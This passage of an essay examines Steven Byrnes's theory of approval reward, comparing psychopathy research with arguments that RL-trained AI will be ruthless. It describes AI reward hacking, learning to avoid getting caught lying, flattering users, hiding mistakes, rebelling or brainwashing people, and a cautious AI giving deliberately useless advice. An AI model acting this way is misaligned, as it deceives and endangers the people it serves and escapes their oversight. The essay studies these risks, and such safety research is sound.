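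Balbuena and colleagues think the high scorers probably wanted revenge. They suggest that such players deter others from defecting, so that psychopathy may paradoxically promote cooperation. But they did not ask the players about their motives, and a vengeful player and a frightened one would both retaliate. Retaliating also doesn't lower a player's payoff in that round, since defecting always earns more than cooperating. Greed alone fits less well, because a greedy player should also defect more often against partners who have just cooperated.

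The defection rates also show how strong the deterrent is. If a partner always cooperates, a high scorer will defect 42% of the time, so the partner will earn an average of .58 × 2.5 = 1.45 points a round. If the partner always defects, the high scorer will defect 78% of the time, and the partner will earn .22 × 5 + .78 × 1 = 1.88. The table gives approximate totals over 40 rounds, assuming the other player keeps to the average rates.

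| Playing against | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low scorer | 55 | 91 | 36 |
| A high scorer | 58 | 75 | 17 |

Harsher retaliation roughly halves the gain from steady defection but does not eliminate it. Pairs of high scorers defected the most, even though each player faced a harsh opponent. If the threat of punishment made players cooperate, these pairs should have cooperated the most.

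Mixed pairs defected less than the others. In the researchers' model of earnings, which adjusts for each player's own choices, high scorers in mixed pairs earned 0.54 points a round more than players in pairs of low scorers. Their low-scoring partners earned 0.33 points more than players in those pairs, though that difference was not significant. The high scorers therefore earned only about a fifth of a point a round more than their partners, and there is little sign that being in a mixed pair reduced the partners' earnings.

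Balbuena and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which strategies that won more points became more common over thousands of generations. Strict "tit-for-tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, drove simulated versions of both groups of students to extinction in all 50 runs. When the researchers replaced it with a version that defected unprovoked 15% of the time and let 15% of defections pass, the simulated high scorers took over in all 50 runs.

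The simulated high scorers won because of a very small advantage. In the reported matches against low and high scorers, a simulated high scorer earned only about one point more than a simulated low scorer, out of 75 to 80. The result depends on the exact defection rates of 60 students playing for cents.

### Learning whom to trust

A calculating person should be good at working out whom to trust. Gaule, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Learning and Preferences in Adolescents With Conduct Problems*, which studied 151 boys aged 11 to 16. Ninety-two had conduct problems, 46 with high callous-unemotional traits and 46 with lower levels, and the other 59 were developing typically.

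In a trust game, background colours showed which of two groups a partner came from. One group usually repaid trust and the other usually did not, so a boy could earn more money by learning to tell them apart. In a coordination game, he had to fit his choice to his partner's. With an unfriendly partner, he did best by accepting the smaller share.

Both groups with conduct problems were worse than typical boys at telling trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. In the coordination game, only the less callous boys with conduct problems did significantly worse. The groups did not differ when they played with computers, so the difficulty seems specific to playing with people. Neither the boys' dislike of unequal payouts nor their prior expectations of others explained the difficulty.

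These boys adapted poorly even when adapting would have benefited them, which doesn't fit the image of a coldly calculating person. Callousness does not seem to be the reason, since the less callous boys had more trouble overall. We can also learn little about approval reward from this result, because the researchers had fixed the partners' choices in advance, so a boy could not win anyone over by being generous.

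### Following rules with and without pride

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways of following a social norm. Most people take pride in following the norms of those they admire, and in punishing people who break them. Others follow a norm only when doing so benefits them on balance, and keep looking for ways around it. Byrnes guesses that about 99% of people follow norms out of pride, which roughly matches common estimates of how rare psychopathy is.

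In an invented example, a train ticket costs £3 and the fine for travelling without one is £80. A proud traveller gets satisfaction worth £4 from being honest. A calculating traveller compares the ticket price with the expected fine, which is £80 multiplied by the chance of an inspection. An impulsive traveller makes the same comparison but counts the fine at a third of its value because it comes later.

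| Chance of inspection | Expected fine | Proud | Calculating | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | Buys ticket | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| 2% | £1.60 | Buys ticket | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |
| 5% | £4.00 | Buys ticket | Buys ticket | Doesn't buy |
| 15% | £12.00 | Buys ticket | Buys ticket | Buys ticket |

When there are no inspections, only the proud traveller buys a ticket. The calculating and impulsive travellers differ only in the third row, where dodging the fare is a bad bet but still tempts the impulsive one, who thinks mainly about today. Researchers therefore need to vary the chance of getting caught to find out which kind of person they are studying.

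Buying a ticket when no inspector is around does not prove that someone takes pride in honesty, because people also follow rules out of habit or concern for others. Byrnes gives an example that helps to recognise habit. He used to follow the rule of wearing boots in snow, but once he understood the reason for it, he began to leave them off when he didn't need them. A calculating traveller who buys tickets out of habit should likewise stop buying them on Sundays after learning that inspectors never work then. Someone who takes pride in honesty should keep buying them for longer.

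Studies link psychopathic traits to weaker attachment to common norms. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores took bribes more readily, and students high in primary psychopathy said they were less inclined to help anonymously. Nero and colleagues found that high scorers were about twice as likely as controls to report having committed a crime. Either calculation or impulse could explain all of these results.

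Breaking the law does not show that a person lacks approval reward either. By Byrnes's account, a boy who admires a gang leader could be proud of robbing a shop. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character type. The commenter then began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before. This is only one person's report, but it illustrates how someone could behave selfishly with their approval reward intact.

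Another test is whether people punish rule-breakers who have not harmed them personally, as pride should lead them to do. The high-scoring students in the prisoner's dilemma retaliated only on their own behalf, which anger or self-protection alone could explain. In a game where players can pay to punish someone who cheated a stranger, people with weak approval reward should usually keep their money. Some might pay anyway because they enjoy hurting people, so researchers would also have to let them punish someone who had done nothing wrong.

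### What keeps a long plan going

Byrnes applies his point about saving for a car to much longer plans, such as that of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. In standard reinforcement learning, a reward *n* steps away counts for only γⁿ of its full value, where γ is slightly below 1. If rewards lost 10% of their value each month of delay, a medical career 180 months away would count for .9¹⁸⁰, or about six billionths, of its value. The student has also never been a doctor, so no past reward from the job could have taught them to want it.

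Byrnes concludes that something must make the chemistry class appealing now, and that this is almost always real or imagined approval. The first claim is plausible, but the second is much less secure, because the student might also enjoy chemistry or like picturing a big house. Byrnes accepts that other drives can support a plan. In his replies to readers, he describes driving to buy food because he is hungry, even though doing so embarrasses him.

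Byrnes supports the stronger claim with "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job to donate more to charity. People who first hear of it often assume that the donor really wants the money and status. Byrnes thinks this is because plans whose first step brings no approval are so rare that they arouse suspicion. But this suspicion is evidence of what people expect of others, and those expectations could be wrong. People may also be suspicious simply because high salaries are attractive.

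If approval supports most long plans and people with psychopathy lack approval reward, they should find it hard to stick to such plans. Yet Byrnes also says that they can be "a bit more like" pure planners, who choose actions for their long-term results and don't care how those actions look to others. Both could be true if people with psychopathy make fewer long plans than others but pursue more unorthodox ones when money or power keeps them interested. The problem is that Byrnes could then count both aimlessness and long-term scheming as support for the hypothesis.

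People with psychopathy tend to be impulsive, but this is weak evidence that they lack the usual support for long plans. The Lifestyle facet measures impulsivity, so high scorers will tend to be impulsive whatever the cause. Byrnes also attributes their impulsivity to low arousal, which could make them impulsive even if approval had nothing to do with planning.

### Callous people with self-control

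A fairer test would be to study people who are callous but not impulsive. If most long plans depend on approval, and callous people lack approval reward, they should have trouble with slow projects even when they have good self-control.

The experiment by Balbuena and colleagues can't separate the two traits, because they chose students by their total scores. The high scorers averaged well above the low scorers on both halves of the questionnaire, with 40 against 26 for selfishness and manipulation, and 26 against 19 for impulsivity and antisocial behaviour.

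The students also did the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of rings one at a time without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. It is easier for people who think several moves ahead. High scorers took 31 moves and 73 seconds on average, and low scorers took 33 moves and 85 seconds, so there is no sign that high scorers were worse at planning. However, a puzzle that takes about a minute cannot show whether someone would stick to a dull plan for years.

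Research on "successful psychopathy", or strong psychopathic traits in people who function well in ordinary life, is more relevant to long-term planning. Balbuena and colleagues describe a study that linked self-centred impulsivity to lower professional satisfaction and fearless dominance to higher satisfaction. Another study they cite suggests that successful people with psychopathic traits may have learned to control their aggression and antisocial urges, which would compensate for the underlying problem without removing it. A labour market study found that people with higher scores were more likely to work in real estate, advertising and management consulting, which rely heavily on persuasion.

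This suggests that impulsivity damages careers more than callousness does. If callous people with good self-control can build a career over decades, approval may not be necessary for long-term plans. But fearless dominance may not be part of psychopathy, and someone can be satisfied with a job they drifted into. Some of these people may also love admiration, so approval could still be what motivates them.

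Byrnes describes a former boss whom he considers a high-functioning sociopath. The man rose from lab technician to head of research at a major university, partly by taking more than his share of the credit for a project. His career suggests patient planning, but he was always in debt even though his salary kept rising. It is also hard to tell whether he wanted high positions for the power they brought or because he enjoyed the prestige.

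### A self-image without approval

When a reader asked Byrnes about the deeper wishes of sociopaths, he first answered that he didn't know. Later, in May 2026, he suggested that weak approval reward leaves some sociopaths without a stable sense of self. On this view, someone who rarely imagines an admiring audience would have urges and plans, but would have less of a feeling that some of these express who they really are.

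Consistent with this, psychodynamic clinicians have described an absent or fragmented self in psychopathy. One account says that such people take a superficial identity from the situation and may feel as if they are watching themselves act. But a manipulative person also has practical reasons to be charming with an investor and humble with a judge, so changing one's manner to suit the company doesn't show that one lacks a stable self-image.

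Many people with psychopathic traits are also grandiose. They may have a clear picture of themselves as superior, which is hard to reconcile with having little self-image. Byrnes could again reply that the grandiose people are a different group, or that their grandiosity comes from a wish to dominate.

Borderline personality disorder is another difficulty because an unstable self-image is one of its diagnostic criteria, yet people with the disorder are often intensely afraid of rejection. So people who care a great deal about how others feel about them can still have an unstable sense of self. Weak approval reward might be one cause, but clinicians could not infer it from the symptom.

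A lack of close relationships may explain a weak sense of self just as well. Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *The Missing “We”* (2026), a therapist's blog post about psychopathy and identity, points out that people often describe themselves through others, as when a grandmother talks about her grandchildren. Someone who formed few attachments would have less to say about themselves, even if they enjoyed approval. To compare the explanations, researchers could ask callous people to describe themselves and test whether their answers depend more on how much they enjoy approval or on how close they feel to anyone.

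Byrnes also argues that approval makes goals easier to change, because people come to want whatever their friends and idols would admire. Someone who simply wants a thing has a reason to keep wanting it, since they would be less likely to get it if they stopped. People without approval reward might therefore have a vague self-image but unusually steady goals. Many people with psychopathy lead erratic lives, which don't suggest steady goals, though low arousal and poor impulse control could hide such goals.

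### Calculating maximisers or impulsive pleasure-seekers

A popular summary by Clearer Thinking describes sociopaths as basing decisions on outcomes, desires and self-interest, with little guilt or fear to hold them back. This description fits both a calculating maximiser, who would give up a pleasure today for a larger gain next year, and an impulsive pleasure-seeker, who would take the pleasure today.

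In the students' games, high scorers were hardly closer than anyone else to the best possible result. If low scorers kept to their average defection rates, a maximiser playing against them would always defect and win about 91 points. A player defecting at the high scorers' rates would win about 81, and low scorers playing each other would win about 80. This is only a rough comparison, because a real maximiser might have tried to build trust instead, and might not have cared much about a few cents.

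People can also weigh the consequences of an act and misjudge them. Balbuena and colleagues cite a study in which people imagined that a partner had been unfaithful. Those with stronger psychopathic traits thought that revenge would have milder consequences for them and that they would be better at it. If they are overconfident, they may think it through, retaliate and still regret the result, which would look to an observer much like a loss of temper.

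As a group, high scorers don't closely resemble either pleasure-seekers or calculating maximisers. They seem able to respond to immediate incentives, such as a harsh opponent or a useful partner, but there is little evidence that they pursue distant goals more single-mindedly than other people do. Those high on the Lifestyle facet are closer to pleasure-seekers. Callous people with good self-control are probably the closest to calculating maximisers, although some may be working towards a promotion mainly because they want their colleagues to admire them.

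## What the human case shows about artificial agents

Byrnes expects a future superintelligence to be a purer calculating maximiser than any person with psychopathy. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that developers will end up with such an agent unless someone invents a way to prevent it. His argument is mostly about algorithms, and the research on psychopathy supports it less than the word "sociopath" suggests.

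### The argument for ruthless AI

Byrnes argues that an AI acting at random would never run a growing company for years or found a new science, so something must steer it towards the rare actions that work. He thinks only two methods can do this in practice. An AI can pursue outcomes, which means it has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms work this way. Or it can imitate people, by learning to predict what a skilled person would do and then doing it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn by imitating vast amounts of human text.

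Some readers asked why there should be only two methods. Byrnes granted that hand-written programs can also do impressive things, but he doubts that they lead to superintelligence, and he thinks he would have heard of any other promising approach. This is a fair guess, but it does not rule out other methods. Developers also combine the two methods, and we cannot predict from the argument how a mixture will behave.

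Byrnes's next premise is that pursuing outcomes makes an agent ruthless unless something in its reward prevents it. An algorithm that searches for a high score will use any route to one, including routes nobody intended. If the score depends on a person's happiness, the agent can raise it by drugging the person. If lying lowers the score only when someone notices, the agent learns not to get caught. Byrnes says that researchers who built such systems in the 2010s know this from experience. One reader replied that an agent's internal scoring could become tied to ideas such as loyalty or promise-keeping, but conceded that a long enough search might find plans that score high for loyalty without being loyal.

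Byrnes argues that reinforcement-learning agents will have no approval reward unless someone builds one. He explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* that almost all published reinforcement-learning agents have "behaviourist" rewards, which depend on what the agent does and not on what it is thinking. Human approval reward responds to thoughts, which is why people can feel proud when alone. Byrnes thinks that if a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever she saw it follow a rule, the robot would come to want her to notice it following rules, but would take no pride in the rules themselves.

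A reader objected that evolution made humans want to be good allies, so similar pressure on AI should have a similar effect. Byrnes answered that evolution shaped the human reward function itself over many generations, whereas AI developers usually write the reward function and train the agent on it.

Imitation remains a possible way to avoid ruthlessness. Byrnes thinks that language models that keep relying on it will never reach superintelligence. If developers do take them further, he thinks they will have to do it by making the models pursue outcomes, which will make them ruthless again.

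### What psychopathy adds

None of these premises is about psychopathy, which is mainly useful here as evidence against the hope that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to care about others. Some people understand well what others want and feel, but don't care. Nero and colleagues found that their high scorers were much less generous than the controls even after adjusting for reasoning ability, so low intelligence doesn't seem to explain the selfishness.

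Psychopathy is good evidence that intelligence doesn't by itself bring concern for others. It is weaker evidence that intelligence can exist without any concern for approval, because most adults with psychopathic traits report enjoying admiration about as much as anyone else. To show that, researchers would need to find a capable person who doesn't care about approval at all, and they haven't clearly done so.

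Byrnes thinks that human brains run on reinforcement learning and planning, and that people used them to invent language, science and industry without being ruthless. *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as proof that rewards can produce agents that are not ruthless. The human case therefore shows that both ruthless and non-ruthless minds can exist, but not which kind developers will build. Psychopathy is rare in people because of human genes and upbringing, and neither applies to a machine, so its rarity doesn't mean that ruthless machines would be rare.

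Several readers thought Byrnes was too generous about ordinary people, given how much cruelty there has been in history. He answered with an imaginary case in which Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is snowed in with her dying daughter and nobody will ever know how she behaves. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would comfort the daughter. He is probably right, but a parent's love for a child is weak evidence of how people treat strangers. One reader replied that if the roles were reversed, many people would choose not to look after a parent.

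### Where the comparison breaks down

A person with psychopathy still gets hungry, tired and bored, and may want sex, comfort and parties. These drives interrupt long schemes and give other people something to bargain with. An artificial agent might have one objective and no need for rest. However, the danger Byrnes describes comes from the agent's indifference to people. It would have no reason to hurt anyone for fun, so the strong link between psychopathic traits and enjoyment of cruelty has no obvious counterpart in such an agent.

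A person with psychopathy also depends on others, such as employers, doctors and people who sell food, and cannot be copied. Byrnes points out that anyone who could build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann could probably run a million copies of it, which could think faster than people and share what they learn. The copies might cooperate if they all wanted the same thing for the world, though not if each wanted money for itself.

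A reader suggested that other agents, human or artificial, would recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes replied that a clever ruthless AI would behave well whenever doing so served its goals. He added that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no trustworthy ones to form an alliance. This second reply doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes the conclusion he is arguing for.

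*On Steven Byrnes' ruthless ASI*, a response from February 2026, emphasizes people's dependence on others. It suggests that children may start with something as simple as liking smiles and learn from there to make people happy. It also suggests that they learn not to scheme because the people they would cheat are usually at least as capable as they are and punish them. If so, humans would need no special circuit for approval, but a superintelligence surrounded by weaker minds would not learn to avoid scheming.

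Byrnes doubts that punishment teaches people to care. He imagines a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts. When a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, with a bus waiting outside, the prisoner will get on the bus, because punishment taught him only that escape was risky. The response suggests that the failed attempts would instead leave him with a lasting belief that escape won't work. The evidence from psychopathy slightly favours Byrnes. People with psychopathy also grow up among equals who punish cheating, and many remain callous, so punishment by equals doesn't teach everyone to care. It might still teach most people to care, if people with psychopathy learn less from punishment than others do.

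Another difference is impulsivity. Many people with psychopathy lead erratic lives and their schemes often fail, whereas developers who train an AI on long projects will reward patience. Byrnes thinks even ordinary humans plan too poorly over the long term to be very effective when ruthless. A patient artificial agent could therefore do much more harm than the human examples suggest.

Whether people with psychopathy enjoy admiration may matter most when comparing them with artificial agents. If many of them have a working approval reward, their behaviour shows how someone acts who has little concern for others but still enjoys approval. An audience could still influence them, and an agent built without any approval reward might behave quite differently.

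### Friendly language models

Today's language models are capable and mostly polite, which seems to contradict Byrnes. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised at how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become while staying friendly. Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, and attributes this to their imitation of humans. A model that predicts what people write will reproduce their apologies, promises and pride in good work, so this behavior doesn't show that approval is rewarding to the model.

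Byrnes's argument in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026) excludes current language models, because they don't choose their actions mainly by reinforcement learning and search. He defends this claim in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), arguing that reinforcement learning may use a fifth or more of the computing power used in training but gives the model far less information per hour than imitative learning does.

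Byrnes illustrates this by counting each doubling of the chance of success as one "bit". In his invented example, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a problem to 0.1%. He counts this as 322 bits, which corresponds to a starting chance of about one in 10¹⁰⁰. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90%, which adds log₂(900) ≈ 10 bits.

The count offers limited reassurance because, as one reader objected, a model's goals may take very little information to specify and still matter more than all the facts it knows. Byrnes mostly agreed. He added that models also acquire goals through imitation. For example, a model that completes "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat can carry out that plan once it has tools. Neither he nor the reader could say how much reinforcement learning it takes to replace such human goals with ruthless ones.

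Byrnes expects the niceness to be diluted further as developers use more reinforcement learning. He contrasts recent models with Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning. Sydney behaved badly, but in a recognisably human way. By July 2026 he was often seeing a different kind of misbehaviour, in which models pursued a goal ruthlessly. He argues that if a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning already does this, that is a bad sign for what more of it will do. The comparison is informal, and the two generations of models differ in many other ways.

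### How far imitation has gone

Byrnes's case against language models as a safe route to superintelligence depends on the premise that imitation never gets far beyond human knowledge. Mathematical results from 2026 have made a simple version of that premise untenable. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was very unlikely to have found it.

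In July, Byrnes responded to these early results by comparing mathematicians reading the new proofs to someone learning a stranger's name, because both add a fact to a framework they already have. A teenager has to spend years building the framework for advanced number theory, which took mathematicians as a group about two centuries to build. In 72 hours of training, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples, surpassed everything people had worked out about chess and Go. Byrnes doesn't think reinforcement learning has done anything similar for language models.

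Larger results followed. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had mentioned in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), also from July, as something a future "brain-like" AI, with algorithms resembling the brain's, might safely solve. In October OpenAI had released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee of outside experts that accepted this proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that it rested on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited. That partly fits Byrnes's view that models build on human frameworks, although human mathematicians do too.

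Byrnes's stronger claim remains untested. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern physics, but he thinks the models would accumulate errors until their work became nonsense. To avoid this, they would need a way to select good ideas, which he thinks would amount to pursuing an objective. Proofs of famous conjectures don't settle whether he is right, because people chose the questions and had already built most of the fields.

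It is also unclear how much of this success came from imitation. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers. Suppose that a proof needs 20 correct steps and an imitation-trained model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is .1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes .95²⁰ ≈ 36%. The model could then prove things it would almost never have proved before, without learning any new kind of step.

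Either explanation creates a difficulty for Byrnes. If the models' ability comes mostly from imitation, then imitation can achieve more than his argument suggests. If it comes mostly from reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning has produced a great deal of ability without making the models ruthless all the time. Byrnes has said he would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone and got one that wasn't psychopathic. He has said he might also be confused by a well-behaved model that could do things its imitation-trained version had almost no chance of doing. The new proofs may be close to that second case, but finding out would require testing the models before and after reinforcement learning.

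### Whether good conduct carries over

If language models do become superintelligent, much will depend on whether they still behave well after further training and in unfamiliar situations. One reader thought they probably would, as long as developers kept training the model's character while it learned. The reader added that people also interpret new experiences through the values they already have. Byrnes replied that open-ended learning needs some objective to check ideas against, and that this objective would eventually overwhelm the model's niceness.

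Experiments give the optimists some support. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from making the choice oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits.

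The failure of direct training resembles the case of Byrnes's robot, which learns when to look obedient, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned the right answers to one type of question. In a later, less encouraging assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. As a team's overall judgement, this probably reflects more cases than a single experiment would, but it is harder to check. The two findings are compatible, since a few methods can generalize well even if most don't.

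### Safe motives that aren't human

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether a safe AI needs anything like human feelings. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI will end up with strange goals and pursue them at humanity's expense. Carlsmith agrees that AI motives may well be strange, and that even slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous if a superintelligence pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power, and that its motives can be very unlike a human's as long as they rule out those actions.

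He compares this to image recognition. Programs that recognise cats process pictures differently from people and so make mistakes no person would, but they are reliable enough to use. An AI could likewise refuse to take over for reasons nobody would recognise as pride or kindness. If so, approval reward would be one of many possible safeguards.

Carlsmith is most hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which could help make later systems safe. He admits that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations, and that an AI with any long-term goals may find a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid. He calls relying on such motives in smarter-than-human AI "extremely dangerous". Byrnes has less hope for obedient AI because he thinks an assistant that aims to please its users will tell them what they want to hear, even when the truth is urgent.

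A reader of his *Notes* proposed another motive that differs from most people's, a strong aversion to risk. A sufficiently cautious AI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on ruling the world. Byrnes replied with an example in which some other company's ruthless AI will soon destroy everyone unless somebody stops it. A cautious AI can

- rebel, with a 50% chance of getting everything it wants and a 50% chance of disaster;
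- offer a plan that sounds good but won't work, and collect $500 before the disaster comes;
- give honest advice, which prevents the disaster only if people follow it.

An AI cautious enough to prefer a certain $500 to rebellion may also prefer the $500 to being honest. Honest advice can be a better choice than rebellion only if people are more than 50% likely to follow it. Caution may therefore prevent a takeover without giving the AI any reason to tell people what they don't want to hear.

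### Building in an approval reward

Byrnes considers giving a brain-like AI both sympathy reward and approval reward, partly because he thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted only to maximise human pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval reward would push against this, because people would object and the AI would care what they thought. Programmers might also leave out human spite by fixing the AI's friend-to-enemy setting so that everyone counts as a friend.

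Programmers would need to find and label the AI's own concepts of human emotions so that the reward function could respond to them. They would then have to make sure that the AI thought about people's feelings when interacting with them. Videos could teach it sympathy, but training it on approval would require live conversations with people who could judge it. Programmers could choose whose approval counted. Nobody knows how to do all this reliably, or how to make the AI care about people but not teddy bears.

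An approval reward could cause trouble even if it worked. Lecture slides from UC San Diego cite OpenAI's GPT-4o as a model that flatters users, and compare it to Instagram and TikTok, which recommend more of what users already like. An AI that enjoyed approval would also have reasons to flatter people, take credit for others' work and hide its mistakes. A reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* noted that people can't easily cheat their own approval reward, because they can't edit their minds and they struggle to fool others. Fake billionaires, for example, usually get found out. A superintelligence might be able to do both. Byrnes shares this worry and has "strong concerns" that approval reward won't work in advanced AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

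An example with invented numbers shows why more power makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI has made a mistake and any deception reduces its pride by 0.5.

| What the AI does | Approval | Lost pride | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the mistake | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hides the mistake and flatters its user | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Alters people's brains so that they adore it | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Pride keeps the AI honest while only the first two options are available, but the same amount of pride is far too weak once the AI can alter brains. To prevent this, pride would have to grow with the seriousness of the deception, as it presumably does in most people, who would feel much worse about brainwashing a friend than about flattering one.

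Byrnes argues both sides of this in an imaginary dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest because they can picture getting caught, and that a superintelligence would find getting caught inconceivable. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly humble, though one politician is weak evidence. Byrnes concludes that some kinds of pride could survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

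Byrnes describes two ways that pride can develop, using the example of a wine lover called Bob. Bob may take pride in knowing about wine because people he admires do, or he may have loved wine first and then come to admire others who share his taste. Byrnes distrusts the first way for AI, because an AI could get the same approval by seeming honest, which is easier to learn than being honest. His favourite plan, though he expects it to fail, is to give an AI a strong dislike of being confused and hope that it comes to take pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and admits that the design resembles his own temperament.

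The research on psychopathy gives another reason not to rely on approval alone. If the callous adults who enjoy admiration have a normal approval reward, it has not made them kind. An AI with approval reward but too little sympathy might also be charming and manipulative. Byrnes wants AIs to have both, but he doesn't know how strong each should be. To help answer such questions, he plans to compare his theory of innate drives with the research on human personality, and ask why some people grow up honest and considerate and others don't.
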